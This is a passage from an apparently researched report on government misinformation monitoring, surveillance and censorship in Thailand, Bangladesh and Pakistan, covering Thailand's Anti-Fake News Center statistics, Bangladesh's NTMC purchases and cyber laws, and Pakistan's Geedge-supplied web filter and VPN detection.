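Section 14 of the 2007 Computer Crime Act punishes people who put false data into a computer system, which includes posting online. The junta's 2016 amendments extended it to "distorted" information. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 100,000 baht, and the offence is non-compoundable, so a complainant cannot end the case by settling. Knowingly forwarding such data is also an offence. If the falsehood harms only a particular person, the maximum prison term is three years and the two sides can settle.

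A police officer told Malainoy that cases begin when the ministry looks through the day's items, picks those it suspects of causing damage and sends the links to the task force, which had about 20 officers stationed at the ministry. The police decide whether each post breaks the law and report back. If a post does, the officer said, investigators identify the author and their address, ask a court for a search warrant and look for the device.

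Fulcrum's *Labelling Fake News*, an analysis by Janjira Sombatpoonsiri of Chulalongkorn University, gives the best available figures on the results. Between November 2019 and December 2021, the Center reported more than 23 million shares of fake news, and police brought cases against 1,193 people, at least 287 of whom had been convicted. Many of them may have been swindlers, but outsiders cannot tell because, as Malainoy found, the authorities do not publish details of fake-news prosecutions.

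### The screening funnel

In the week from 29 August to 4 September 2025, the Center took in about 1.2 million messages and flagged 712 as needing verification. Social listening found 693 of these, and the public sent in the other 19. Staff reduced the 712 messages to 166 issues for formal checks, and agencies had answered 62 of them when the ministry published the figures, according to The Nation's *Fake news on ‘Thailand violating ceasefire’ sparks public confusion* (2025).

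The numbers were very different by the following summer. Khaosod English's *DE Warns of Fake Police Fund Recovery Facebook Page* (2026) reported that the Center screened 110,123 messages and flagged 11,008 on 25 July 2026 alone. The other rows in the table come from The Nation's *DES clarifies fake news on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2025) and Khaosod English's *DE confirms new ETDA ad verification rule* (2026) and *DE Warns of Fake “Thai Sang Ngan” Facebook Page* (2026).

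| Period | Messages screened | Flagged | Share flagged | Issues | Flagged messages per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 June 2025 | 849,898 | 509 | 0.06% | 149 | 3 |
| 29 August–4 September 2025 | 1.20 million | 712 | 0.06% | 166 | 4 |
| 7 June 2026 | 130,496 | 4,716 | 3.6% | 24 | 197 |
| 25 July 2026 | 110,123 | 11,008 | 10.0% | 29 | 380 |
| 1 August 2026 | 108,910 | 8,026 | 7.4% | 19 | 422 |

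The 2025 rows cover a week and the 2026 rows a single day, so daily intake was about the same in both years, between 110,000 and 170,000 messages. But the share that the Center flagged rose more than a hundredfold. The increase came after early October 2025, when the share was still about 0.1 percent, based on figures in The Nation's *Thai Digital Ministry Debunks Top Fake News* (2025).

The ministry does not explain the rise in its bulletins. A surge in false claims is an unlikely cause, because the number of separate issues barely changed, at 21 to 24 a day in the 2025 weeks and 19 to 29 on the 2026 days. The number of flagged messages behind each issue, however, rose from three or four to several hundred. Most likely, the Center began counting every copy of a suspicious post instead of a few examples.

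The share of messages the Center flags varies from day to day. It was 2.1 percent on 9 June (Khaosod English, *DE warns of fake PEA LINE registration channel scam*, 2026) and 11.4 percent on 2 August (Khaosod English, *DE Warns of Fake “Anti-Electronic Fraud Center” Facebook Page*, 2026). If the Center counts each copy of a message, one viral scam could cause a swing of that size. A looser classifier could also cause it by flagging more posts of every kind. The number of issues would still stay level because staff and agencies can handle only about two dozen a day.

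The Center's intake figures are odd too. It screened 130,496 messages on 7 June and 130,438 two days later. Real conversation is not that steady, so the software probably collects up to a fixed quota. The ministry has also changed what it counts in the past. Chaiwut put the intake at 95 million messages a month. The ministry's running total was 800 million in July 2022 (Tortermvasana, *Fake news crackdown sees cases top 16,000*, 2022) and 1.18 billion three years later (The Nation, *DES Ministry to escalate measures to counter fake news through AFNC*, 2025). At Chaiwut's rate, that increase of 380 million would have taken four months. The shares are therefore a poor guide to how much falsehood there is in Thailand, or to how strict the Center has become.

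### A day's screening, worked through

The ministry has published no error rates for its software, so this example uses the same hypothetical rates as the earlier case of an agency screening a million posts: 1 percent of messages are false, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On 110,000 daily messages, it would flag 990 correctly and 5,445 wrongly, so its precision would again be about 15 percent.

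The classifier flags 6,435 messages, or 5.9 percent of the total, within the range the Center reported in the summer of 2026. A flagged share of this size is compatible with most of the flags being wrong. It doesn't establish that the Center's software has these error rates, since a very accurate system would flag just as many messages if more of them were false. To reach 90 percent precision in the same example, the classifier could wrongly flag only 110 messages a day, an error rate of about 0.1 percent instead of 5.

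The 2025 system was evidently choosing a few popular items for staff to examine, as officials had described in 2019, rather than trying to find every falsehood. If 1 percent of that week's 1.2 million messages were false, the 712 flags would have missed at least 94 percent of those 12,000 messages, even if every flag was right. Before the launch, Buddhipongse claimed that almost 80 percent of online posts were false or misleading, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Thailand to open hub for 'fake news' monitoring*. If he was right, the Center missed nearly a million in a week.

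By the end of July 2025 the Center had examined 41,882 cases. The ministry gave verdicts for 21,622 of them: 8,577 accurate, 7,714 false, 2,456 misleading and 2,875 with too little information to judge. Accurate items outnumbered false ones even though software and staff had already filtered the items and government agencies judged them. Being selected for a check was therefore weak evidence that a claim was untrue.

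A flag has no legal force, and a government critic who is flagged will usually face no consequences. On 25 July the 11,008 flagged messages yielded 29 issues, of which agencies answered 17. But an officer who treated a flag as grounds for suspicion would, in the invented example, be wrong about 85 of every 100 people flagged. The risk is also unlikely to be the same for all topics. A classifier with an average error rate of 5 percent could be wrong much more often about posts on the army if its developers trained it on the Center's past verdicts and those include many army denials.

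The risk to critics is greater once staff take over from the software. Staff choose which flagged stories to pursue, and the Center publishes no list of those they passed over. One member of the public told Malainoy that officials could ignore a false story if it helped people they favoured. If staff pursue a critic's post, the agency it criticises decides whether the post is true. A post flagged by mistake can then be officially declared false and referred to the police.

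### What the Center calls fake

Much of the Center's output is useful. Its warnings in the summer of 2026 concerned fake Facebook pages offering to recover money for fraud victims, a fake account posing as the electricity authority, and similar scams. These are easy to check, because the police know whether a page is theirs, and a prompt warning can protect someone's savings.

Scams and health claims are more prominent in the headlines than in the caseload. In the week of the 712 flags, 104 of the 166 issues fell under government policy, public administration, morality and national security. Twenty concerned health products and illegal goods, and 32 concerned cybercrime. Many of the 104 were probably harmless rumours about cash handouts, but the category also includes the subjects on which the government is least neutral.

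The most widely shared fake story that week was that Thailand had violated its ceasefire with Cambodia. The ministry asked the Thai army and the defence ministry, which said it was false. They may have been right, but they are not reliable sources on their own side's compliance. The denial stressed that Thailand had let ASEAN observers inspect every site, but it cited no finding by those observers. One item the ministry labelled fake in July 2026 was that Thailand could divide the island of Koh Kood with Cambodia because of overlapping territorial claims. That is closer to a legal argument, perhaps a bad one, than to a statement that a database can refute.

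Sombatpoonsiri looked at 244 stories about government policy that the Center checked between October 2019 and January 2022, 148 of which it had labelled false. Most of its rulings on cash benefits and scams were sound, as was its rejection of conspiracy theories about Muslim migration. The problems were in its rulings on stories that could hurt the government. When people read a higher ceiling on public debt as a sign of mismanagement, the Center published economic figures and called the interpretation fake. When critics said that Thailand had turned down a gift of Moderna vaccine from Singapore, the Center relied on a foreign ministry statement that Thailand had preferred a swap, which comes close to confirming the criticism.

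In March 2020 the Center also rejected reports that Thai Airways was bankrupt, citing the airline itself. Fifteen months later the company needed its creditors' approval for a debt restructuring to survive. This case is more forgivable because a false claim can become true a year later, but the Center was at fault for leaving the old verdict uncorrected.

Sombatpoonsiri found only two items about the opposition Future Forward Party that the Center had flagged as fake, although organised smear campaigns targeted the party and the army allegedly sponsored some of them. Victims of those campaigns asked the ministry and the Center to act but got little response. False claims that suit the authorities are therefore scarce in the database, as they probably are in the Turkish one.

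### The Center, the ministry, the police and the army

Most documented cases do not show the Center silencing the government's opponents, though critics often describe it as an instrument for doing so. Amnesty International interviewed 18 activists, politicians, lawyers and academics between October 2019 and April 2020 for a briefing that described prosecutions of people who had criticised the police, the army and the Election Commission. Police also questioned people whose posts about the government or the monarchy had gone viral, and made them delete the posts without showing a warrant or a summons. Many of the prosecutions began before the Center opened, and Amnesty does not say that the Center identified any of these people. Amnesty objected to the Center because it thought the ministry should not check facts at all, and it asked the government to use independent checkers instead.

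The ministry's own record is worse than the Center's. In 2021 the ministry and the Prime Minister's Office filed a complaint accusing the opposition politician Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit of spreading fake news and insulting the monarchy, after he questioned the role of a vaccine producer owned by the king. In February 2022 the ministry blocked a website that hosted a petition against the royal insult law, citing the Computer Crime Act and the Gambling Act, according to Freedom House's *Thailand*. The ministry did not need screening software to block the site, and courts upheld the block twice.

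Other agencies can use the law without the Center's help. In March 2020 a man wrote on Facebook that nobody had screened him for Covid-19 when he landed at Bangkok's main airport. The airport operator disputed this, and the authorities charged him and held him for 12 days without bail. The police have also run their own, similarly named Anti-Fake News and Security Center. GovInsider's *Thai Police to monitor social media accounts* describes procurement papers from the police technology crime division for software that would follow chosen accounts, monitor their followers and anyone who liked or shared their posts, and map the network. Such software would be a much more direct instrument against dissidents than the Center's daily sweep, though the papers show only what the police wanted to buy, not what they did with it.

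The most serious allegations concern the army and the police. In 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported on an operation it codenamed JUICYJAM, which used an anonymous social media persona called Big Sister Juk Khlong Sam. The persona published pro-democracy activists' personal details to harm them, and violence and prosecutions often accompanied the exposure. It had almost 110,000 followers on X, most of them apparently real people.

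According to Prachatai, an independent Thai news site, Citizen Lab linked the persona to the plans of a military-led Cyber Team using documents that Chayaphon Satondee, an opposition MP, had disclosed in parliament in March 2025. Its researchers concluded from the kind of personal information exposed that some of it could only have come from government agencies, most likely the police, but they did not trace a particular leak. The harm to the targets had little to do with judging whether posts were true. Exposing someone's identity number or travel history requires access to official records, which a classifier does not provide.

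At a parliamentary hearing on 1 May 2025, the army's spokesman, Winthai Suvaree, denied that the persona belonged to the state. He attributed its appearance on a screen at army headquarters in 2021 to one person's mistake. He also said that the army's social listening consisted of tracking keywords and that the army used no additional electronic surveillance tools. The police spokesman said he knew nothing about a police-related image that had appeared on the persona's page but was open to looking into it.

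None of the reporting on JUICYJAM implicates the Anti-Fake News Center. Five days after the hearing, however, the political scientist Chaiyan Chaiyaporn asked the police to prosecute the exiled historian Somsak Jeamteerasakul for defamation and for violating the Computer Crime Act, the law that the Center works with. Somsak had accused Chaiyan of belonging to the army's network.

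## Bangladesh: monitoring before and after the Hasina government

Bangladesh built most of its monitoring system during Sheikh Hasina's fifteen years in office and has changed governments twice since. After the uprising of August 2024, an interim government under the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus set out to abolish the system's central agency, the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), which intercepts calls and internet traffic for the police and intelligence services. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which Hasina's government had harassed for years, took power after the election of February 2026 and approved money to expand the NTMC's filters.

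### The rumours of 2018

In the summer of 2018, students in Dhaka demonstrated for safer roads after a speeding bus killed two students. Rumours about the protests spread on Facebook, and officials blamed them for the violence that followed. The home minister promised to identify everyone who had spread the rumours and said that "none will be spared, be they students, teachers or political leaders", according to Privacy International's *Amid Crackdown in Bangladesh, Government Forces Continue Spytech Shopping Spree*. A cyber crime officer in the Dhaka police said his unit had found more than a thousand accounts spreading fake news, along with the IP addresses and mobile phones behind them, a kind of tracing that relies on providers' records rather than AI.

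In July 2019 the telecommunications minister, Mustafa Jabbar, announced a system to control what people posted. Arab News' *Bangladesh plans social media ‘intervention’* (2019) quoted his hope that from September nobody would be able to "circulate anything on a whim". As background, it cited the 2018 protests, the rumours before that year's parliamentary election, and a 2012 attack in which a mob burned a Buddhist village in Ramu, apparently because of a Facebook post. The Ramu attack is a strong argument for being able to act on a rumour within hours. Jabbar said the plan had nothing to do with stifling dissent, but the human rights activist Nur Khan feared that officials would use it to stop reasonable criticism of the government.

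The rumours gave the government a justification for a system it was already planning. On 13 June 2018, weeks before the protests, the Daily Star reported that the government would buy equipment for the NTMC to step up its surveillance of phones, email and social networks. The Digital Security Act was also in draft by then. The stated target soon shifted away from falsehood. In February 2019, the Daily Star's *NTMC will soon be able to block anti-govt propaganda* reported that the agency would filter anti-government propaganda and content used for crime. Anti-government propaganda could include accurate reports, such as one about a minister's bank account.

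The Mirror Asia's *Funding woes stall NTMC's censorship gear* describes a project costing 1.5 billion taka, about 18 million dollars at the time, that was launched in 2019 under the Digital Security Act to monitor, filter and block harmful content. The article is about the NTMC but does not explicitly say that the NTMC ran the project. In the same period, the government blocked Al Jazeera's website, the Sweden-based investigative site Netra News and the largest Bengali blogging platform.

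Jabbar also said that local experts could now intervene on content uploaded from any account, which was probably an exaggeration. Facebook encrypts the traffic between a phone and its servers. Filtering equipment at a telephone company can detect that a customer is using Facebook, and can slow or block the whole site, but it cannot read or remove individual posts. The government needs Facebook's help to do that. According to The Mirror Asia, the NTMC worked with the company to deactivate thousands of accounts, including some that impersonated Hasina. Since then, Bangladeshi governments have put much of their effort into getting more help than the platforms wanted to give.

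### Prosecutions under the Digital Security Act

Parliament passed the Digital Security Act in September 2018. It allowed courts to jail people for online material that spread rumours or tarnished the image of the state. A minister said in June 2023 that people had filed 7,000 cases under it, according to Freedom House, which wrote that the government and its supporters used the Act in a partisan way. The Centre for Governance Studies, a Dhaka research group, found only 189 new cases in the year to mid-2023. The minister's total averages about 1,500 a year, so unless filings had fallen sharply, the Centre missed most cases.

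In 2020, a member of parliament from the ruling party filed a case against the photojournalist Shafiqul Islam Kajol over Facebook posts. Kajol disappeared the next day, and when he reappeared 53 days later, the authorities detained him under the Act. Amnesty International called him a prisoner of conscience. The complainant already knew about the posts, so finding them did not require monitoring software. Somebody may have tracked Kajol's phone in order to abduct him, but there is no public evidence of it.

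His case resembles the Turkish ones, in which a powerful person took offence and complained. Bangladesh came closest to prosecution by mass monitoring in 2018, when the Dhaka police said they had traced a thousand accounts, but the officer described identifying the accounts, not convicting their owners. Monitoring may still have produced the evidence in some cases, because there are thousands of files that nobody outside the courts has read.

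### What the Hasina government bought

Tech Global Institute, a nonprofit research group, published *The Digital Police State* in August 2025 after studying government purchasing records and foreign export documents for a year. According to Dhaka Stream, the study found that Bangladesh had spent nearly $190 million on surveillance and spyware between 2015 and 2025, at least $40 million of it on Israeli technology, and had bought or used at least 160 technologies. The researchers think the true figures are higher because many purchases left no public record. In The Daily Star's *How Bangladesh has been building a digital police state*, the institute's head of research, Shahzeb Mahmood, put the number at more than 200 devices and software systems for 2016 to 2024, perhaps because he counted items of equipment separately.

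Bangladesh has no diplomatic relations with Israel and prohibits buying from it directly, so Israeli products arrived through companies in Cyprus, Singapore and Hungary, whose governments control exports. Cypriot export documents show that the Israeli-owned firm Coralco Tech sold spyware worth an estimated $1.6 million to Bangladesh's military intelligence directorate through its Singapore operations. The Daily Star (2025) reported that the NTMC paid 521 million taka for a portable surveillance system from Passitora, one of whose directors was a Tel Aviv firm. Other sellers were in France, Germany, the United States, Canada and Britain.

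The researchers wrote that purchases rose sharply before or just after the national elections of 2018 and 2024, which suggested to them that the government meant to suppress opposition. The yearly figures fit this only loosely. Spending was by far the highest in 2022, at $88.3 million, almost half of the ten-year total, but the election was not until January 2024. Interception equipment takes a long time to install, so the government might well have bought it in 2022 to prepare for that election. But it might also have bought it then because it had a budget to spend and a new general in charge of the NTMC.

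It is also unclear whether the money was spent. The NTMC accounted for at least $78.3 million of the 2022 total. In February 2022 a cabinet committee approved its plan to buy filtering equipment for 2.21 billion taka, roughly $26 million, but The Mirror Asia reported around mid-2024 that the finance ministry had still not released the funds. If the study counted approvals, the 2022 peak includes equipment that may never have arrived.

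The study put the NTMC's total spending from 2018 to 2024 at nearly $90 million, which leaves less than $12 million for all the years except 2022. That is too little to cover the 2019 filtering project. Either another agency paid for the project or the study's total omits it.

### Social media monitoring, phone spyware and AI

Spyware infects one person's phone and gives its operator access to the messages, microphone and files. The study describes malware hidden in ordinary ride-sharing, food delivery and shopping apps. Social media monitoring covers public posts, and filtering blocks access to certain material. Fighting misinformation can be a reason to monitor public posts and perhaps to filter material, but not to read private messages, which by definition have not misled the public.

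The table sorts the main systems that Dhaka Stream lists. It also includes recognition systems from CADE's *Tech Global Institute submission to the OHCHR on digital surveillance*, which summarizes evidence the institute gave to the UN human rights office.

| System | Buyer | What it does | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content blocking and filtering | NTMC | Stops users reaching sites or content | None reported |
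| Social media, messaging and web monitoring | The government's computer incident team | Watches posts and some private messages | None reported |
| Deep packet inspection | NTMC | Examines traffic in order to identify, slow or block it | None reported |
| FinFisher and other spyware | Military intelligence, among others | Takes control of chosen devices | None reported |
| Wi-Fi and mobile interception, jamming | Police and the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit | Intercepts or cuts communications, mainly at protests | None reported |
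| Facial and vehicle recognition | Not specified | Matches faces and vehicles to records | Yes |

Only the recognition systems are necessarily AI, and they identify people in the street rather than false claims online. Some of the monitoring products may well contain classifiers, which vendors have offered for years, but nobody has documented one being used on Bangladeshi posts. Dhaka Stream's account also calls the computer incident team's social media tools "spyware", so the study's spending totals cannot show how much went to monitoring public posts and how much to breaking into phones.

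The equipment did not keep the government in power. In July 2024, as students organised on social media against Hasina, the authorities restricted mobile internet for 11 days, according to Freedom House's *Bangladesh*. They would have had less reason to cut off everybody if they could have picked out and suppressed the posts they disliked. More than a thousand people died before Awami League leaders fled in early August.

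### Abolishing the NTMC

The interim government dismissed and arrested the chief of the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC). *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025), a briefing from the European Union Agency for Asylum, summarises UN investigators' findings on the NTMC. The police, military intelligence, civilian intelligence and the Rapid Action Battalion were all built into its structure, which gave them extensive and unchecked access to its surveillance. The NTMC justified this with vague provisions in a 2001 telecommunications law. Transparency International Bangladesh and an association of mobile phone users called for the NTMC's abolition within weeks of Hasina's fall.

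Closing the office would not have ended agencies' access to user data because, as Mahmood points out, the standard 4G licence obliges operators to give agencies such as the NTMC real-time access to user information and to allow bulk interception and live monitoring of their databases. An operator that refuses can lose its licence. In 2019 the High Court held that routinely collecting telecommunications data without a warrant violated the constitutional right to privacy, but it issued no clear guidelines and little changed. In February 2025, six months into the interim government's term, the Rapid Action Battalion was still acquiring interception vehicles and training officers to use them at large gatherings.

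On 24 December 2025 the interim government approved an amendment to the telecommunications law. BSS, the state news agency, reported that the amendment abolished the NTMC and replaced it with a Centre for Information Support under the home ministry. The centre could intercept communications only with the approval of a quasi-judicial council, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt ends NTMC, tightens phone tapping rules* (2025), and the amendment permanently barred the government from shutting down the internet.

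Critics doubted that this amounted to abolition. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, investors and rights groups, warned before the election that the government had reportedly abandoned earlier proposals to dismantle the NTMC and the surveillance system behind it. Its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* describes a centre with broad surveillance powers and a council chaired by the home secretary, with members from the law ministry and the armed forces. The home secretary would therefore oversee interception by a body in their own ministry. The government had allowed ten days for consultation on the draft and then revised it without further consultation.

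On 30 January 2026, five weeks after the cabinet approved its abolition, the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC) advertised a contract to improve the security of its systems, according to its procurement record, *Invitation for Contract Awards Detail* (2026).

### Round-the-clock flagging before the election

The interim government also set up an operation against election misinformation, while civil society groups monitored the campaign separately. *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026), from the Bangladeshi technology news site DigiBanglaTech, describes how the government operation worked. Staff looked for suspicious posts and checked them. The National Cyber Security Agency, with a team of 21 working around the clock, passed verified reports to the telecommunications regulator, which asked Facebook, TikTok or Instagram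 to remove the posts. The platforms reviewed each request under their own rules.

The clearest example was an AI-generated video on Facebook on the night of 26 January, which showed Yunus falsely announcing that there would be no voting. Anyone who believed it might have stayed at home, and the cabinet could establish that it was false by asking him. The agency found the video and reported it at once. The official account of the operation mentions AI only as the means of making the video. In describing it, the secretary of the technology ministry's ICT division mentioned no software that found or judged posts.

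Platforms removed about 29 percent of the content that officials reported in the month before 27 January. The secretary presented this as a success and said that people evaded removal by changing spellings or presentation. But platforms may also have been slow or short of Bengali-speaking staff, or they may have reviewed the posts and judged many to be lawful political speech. Outsiders have no list of the requests, or even their number, so they cannot tell which.

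Military intelligence, civilian intelligence and the police Special Branch ran their own 24-hour monitoring teams. The secretary said that several agencies often reported the same item, which helped it get the highest priority. These duplicate reports make the removal rate harder to interpret, since one video might be counted several times. They also put pressure on platforms, whose moderators might treat four complaints from the same government as four independent judgements.

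The interim government showed less restraint toward Hasina and the Awami League. In December 2024 prosecutors obtained a court order banning the online publication of Hasina's speeches, and in May 2025 the government banned all activities of the party. Freedom House found that security forces had arbitrarily arrested hundreds of people, including online journalists, for real or perceived support of the party, and had detained others in connection with their social media activity. It did not attribute these arrests to monitoring tools. The ban on Hasina's speeches outlasted the interim government, and at the end of June 2026 BSS reported an official reminder that the media must obey it.

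### Where the ordinance and the equipment stand

The interim government issued its telecommunications amendment shortly before the vote. DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Transformation Through New Regulatory Ordinance* (2026) reported that the amendment also brought Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp directly under the telecommunications law. An ordinance needs parliament's approval to last, and reports conflict about what happened next.

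DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026) says that parliament passed the amendment on 9 April without opposition. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who had led the reform as a special assistant to Yunus, confirmed that parliament had adopted the ordinance. He said it kept the ban on shutdowns and some checks on surveillance, but he regretted compromises that included "expanded agency access" for surveillance. However, The Financial Express' *NTMC moves to strengthen systems for filtering anti-government online content* says that the restructuring of the NTMC stalled because the new government did not take the reforms through parliament, and Views Bangladesh's *NTMC increasing capacity to prevent anti-government propaganda* reports the same. Most likely, a telecommunications act did pass but has not replaced the NTMC, either because parliament altered that provision or because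 nobody has carried it out.

According to procurement records, the NTMC awarded its security contract, worth 225 million taka, on 30 April and signed it on 14 May, still under its old name and as an agency of the home ministry. Around the same time, a cabinet purchasing committee approved 949 million taka, nearly $8 million, for the first phase of an expansion of the NTMC's content blocking and filtering system. A local company, Global Brand, will supply equipment from several international manufacturers. The official documents do not name the products, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include AI or which countries' export rules apply.

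In May the counter-terrorism police also invited bids for a "Social Media Data Acquisition & Analysis Tool", to be delivered within 60 days. The notice gives no specification (Bangladesh Police, 2026), but such a tool would collect data and probably map accounts. Terrorism is a real threat in Bangladesh, and countering it is a legitimate use of the tool, but the Hasina government's surveillance also gained momentum after a terrorist attack on a Dhaka bakery in 2016.

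### Misinformation returns to the cyber law

The offence of spreading rumours has returned in stages. English-language reports translate the current law's name as either the Cyber Security Act or the Cyber Protection Act.

| Date | Law | Government | Effect on online speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Digital Security Act | Awami League | Jail for rumours and for tarnishing the state's image |
| 2023 | Cyber Security Act | Awami League | Kept many of the same offences, some with lighter penalties |
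| May 2025 | Cyber Security Ordinance | Interim | Repealed the 2023 act but kept rules on content removal and some speech offences |
| 10 April 2026 | Cyber Security Act | BNP | Turned the ordinance into a permanent law |
| 30 June 2026 | First amendment | BNP | Deadlines for platforms to remove content, new definitions of misinformation, stricter penalties |
| September 2026 | Second amendment, draft | BNP | Up to ten years in prison for rumours and disinformation |

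The interim government's ordinance improved the law, and Freedom House raised two of Bangladesh's scores as a result. One rose because the ordinance was more transparent about blocking and gave people more ways to appeal, and the other because the 2023 act, with its severe penalties, was no longer in force. But the ordinance left the removal powers in place. Anjum and Csontos (2025), in *Bangladesh interim government’s ‘right’ to uninterrupted internet access is a sham*, had already called an early draft an anticlimactic end to a highly anticipated reform.

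The home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, told parliament on 8 June that the BNP wanted to go further because platforms ignored most requests to remove harmful content. He said they did so because no Bangladeshi law obliged them to comply, whereas some neighbouring countries had compelled Meta to act within 24 hours. This is a fair description of the problem, and a 24-hour deadline would greatly help a woman whose blackmailer has posted a fabricated video of her. But the example he gave, according to BSS's *Govt to amend cyber security act to check misinformation* (2026), was the "character assassination" of important politicians and their families in the name of free speech.

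Parliament passed the first amendment on 30 June. A committee had three days to examine it, and members voted down requests from Jamaat-e-Islami and independent lawmakers to seek public opinion. BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026) reported that platforms must now remove disputed content within a set time, and that the telecommunications regulator and other authorised agencies may block content and demand user data. In January a platform could decline an official's request. The amendment limits that discretion, whether a post was flagged rightly or wrongly.

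The second draft provides for punishment as well as removal. Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, a joint statement by four rights groups, says that a new section 26A would carry up to ten years in prison, a fine of four million taka, or both, for publishing or sharing rumours and disinformation online. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Bangladeshi journalists face 10-year jail terms for ‘unverified’ reporting* (2026), the draft would criminalise reporting that officials deem unverified and allow the authorities to deregister news outlets. "Unverified" reporting can be accurate, for example when it relies on a reliable anonymous source in a ministry that will not confirm the story.

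The government denies any such purpose. At a meeting with editors on 10 September, the information minister, Andaleeve Rahman, acknowledged that earlier governments had used laws such as the Digital Security Act to suppress the media, and promised to remove ambiguous words that could invite misuse. BSS's *Govt has no intention to muzzle press freedom* (2026) also quotes the home minister, who justified the law by citing online fraud, sextortion, blackmail of women and the disruption of religious harmony. These are serious crimes, but most can be defined without mentioning rumours or unverified news.

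The ambiguities remained in November. Amnesty International objected that officials could act against content merely "likely to" undermine security or create communal hatred, and that the draft defined humiliation partly as injuring someone's "personal dignity and self-respect", according to IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026). That definition would cover most political cartoons. The second amendment was still a proposal on 23 November, when Amnesty asked the government to withdraw it. Three days later, Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh* (2026), an open letter from several organisations, urged the government to restore the safeguards it had already removed from the interim reforms.

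## Pakistan: a national web filter and its change of suppliers

Pakistan's telecommunications regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), runs a national filter called the Web Monitoring System. It is the same sort of equipment that Bangladesh is expanding. Its operators can block websites and apps, slow connections and look for people who get around the blocks, but they mostly cannot read what anyone posts. Pakistan punishes false posts separately, under a cybercrime law that a different agency enforces.

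Outsiders know much more about this filter than about Bangladesh's because more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, the Chinese company that supplies the current version. On 9 September 2025, Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) announced the findings of a year-long investigation with newsrooms and technical groups. The files, more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages, became public two days later, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*.

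### How the filter recognises a site

A computer opens a website in several steps, and a censor can interfere at each one. The computer first looks up the site's numerical address, usually without encryption, and the censor can send back a false answer. The computer then connects to the address, which the censor can block, though this also blocks any other sites at that address. Next, the computer sets up encryption with an opening message that normally includes the site's name in readable form. Deep packet inspection equipment can read the name and break the connection if the name is on a blocklist. If a site does not use encryption, the equipment can also search the text of its pages. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, uses all these methods, according to *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026).

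Encryption hides everything after the opening message, so PTA, like the Bangladeshi authorities, cannot remove an individual post without the platform's help. It can instead block the platform for everyone. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025), the Spanish summary of the investigation, reports that Pakistan regularly blocks whole services, including Wikipedia, TikTok and X.

When PTA issued the first tender for the system in 2018, it wanted software that would crawl the internet for keywords and block "immoral" material, according to Amnesty International's slides *Shadows of Control* (2025). The technology was not good enough, so PTA instead got a system that blocked whatever was on its list. A language model could now do the crawling, at least on public pages, and a policy-following classifier like CoPE could supply the filter with addresses to block. There is no public evidence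 that PTA has tried this.

The list had 650,000 entries in December 2023. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) reported that PTA had blocked more than 1.4 million web addresses since 2016, rarely notifying users. Just before the general election of 8 February 2024, the blocked sites included those of the opposition party Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), its candidates and the investigative news outlet Fact Focus. These blocks are the clearest documented case of political censorship by web filtering in Pakistan. The evidence comes from volunteers' connection tests, collected by the Open Observatory of Network Interference.

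Amnesty took the election blocks as proof that telecommunications companies were using the new firewall effectively. The tests show only that the sites were unreachable, and the older filter could have blocked them. The tests may also miss many other blocked sites. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) compared 6.9 million domains from the Geedge leak with the two lists that censorship researchers use most. Of the censored domains they found from five test locations, nearly 94 percent (about 299,000) were missing from those lists.

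PTI was in power when the system was installed. Ahmed (2019), in *Privacy under threat*, described the government's plan as apparently the country's most invasive web monitoring to date.

### VPNs and machine learning

A virtual private network, or VPN, defeats most of this filtering. It encrypts all of a customer's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, so the censor sees a single connection but not the names of the sites visited. To block that traffic, the censor has to recognise the VPN itself. Common VPN protocols such as OpenVPN and WireGuard begin with distinctive exchanges that a fixed rule can detect. A censor can also contact a suspicious server and check whether it responds like a VPN. Tools that imitate ordinary web browsing are harder to detect.

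Machine learning is most useful against disguised VPNs. The filter can't read the contents of their packets, but it can measure the packets' size, timing and direction, and a model can learn which patterns tend to come from VPNs. Sandvine, the Canadian company that supplied the first version of Pakistan's filter, was already advertising behavioural analytics and machine learning in 2019, according to Naya Daur (2019).

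The leaked files also mention a student thesis that used Pakistani data. Lantern, which makes an app for evading censorship, describes it in *Pakistan*, which lists findings from the leak. An AI model extracted these findings, so they are leads more than established facts. The thesis was about detecting VPNs, proxies and the anonymity network Tor with a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections, here probably those between customers and servers. The training data was one day of traffic records from a database whose name matches Geedge's code for Pakistan. The labels came from Spur, a commercial service that tracks such servers. The thesis does not show that the model ever ran on Pakistan's network.

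The labels are much better than those in the Turkish presidency's dataset. An engineer can test whether a server runs a VPN, and Spur has no stake in Pakistani politics, so a high precision score would mean roughly what it appears to mean. The traffic records are also valuable, because very few researchers have access to a whole country's real traffic, and the survey *VPN Traffic Analysis* highlights the limits of the benchmark data they usually rely on. *The Internet Coup*, by Amnesty's partner InterSecLab, argues that Chinese companies learn from their foreign deployments, and the thesis would be an example of this.

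Blocking VPNs can disrupt ordinary work even when the filter detects them accurately. Banks, exporters and freelancers use VPNs for their jobs, and the traffic doesn't show why someone needs one. In 2024 there were reports of slow internet across Pakistan and of a requirement to register VPNs.

### From a connection to a name

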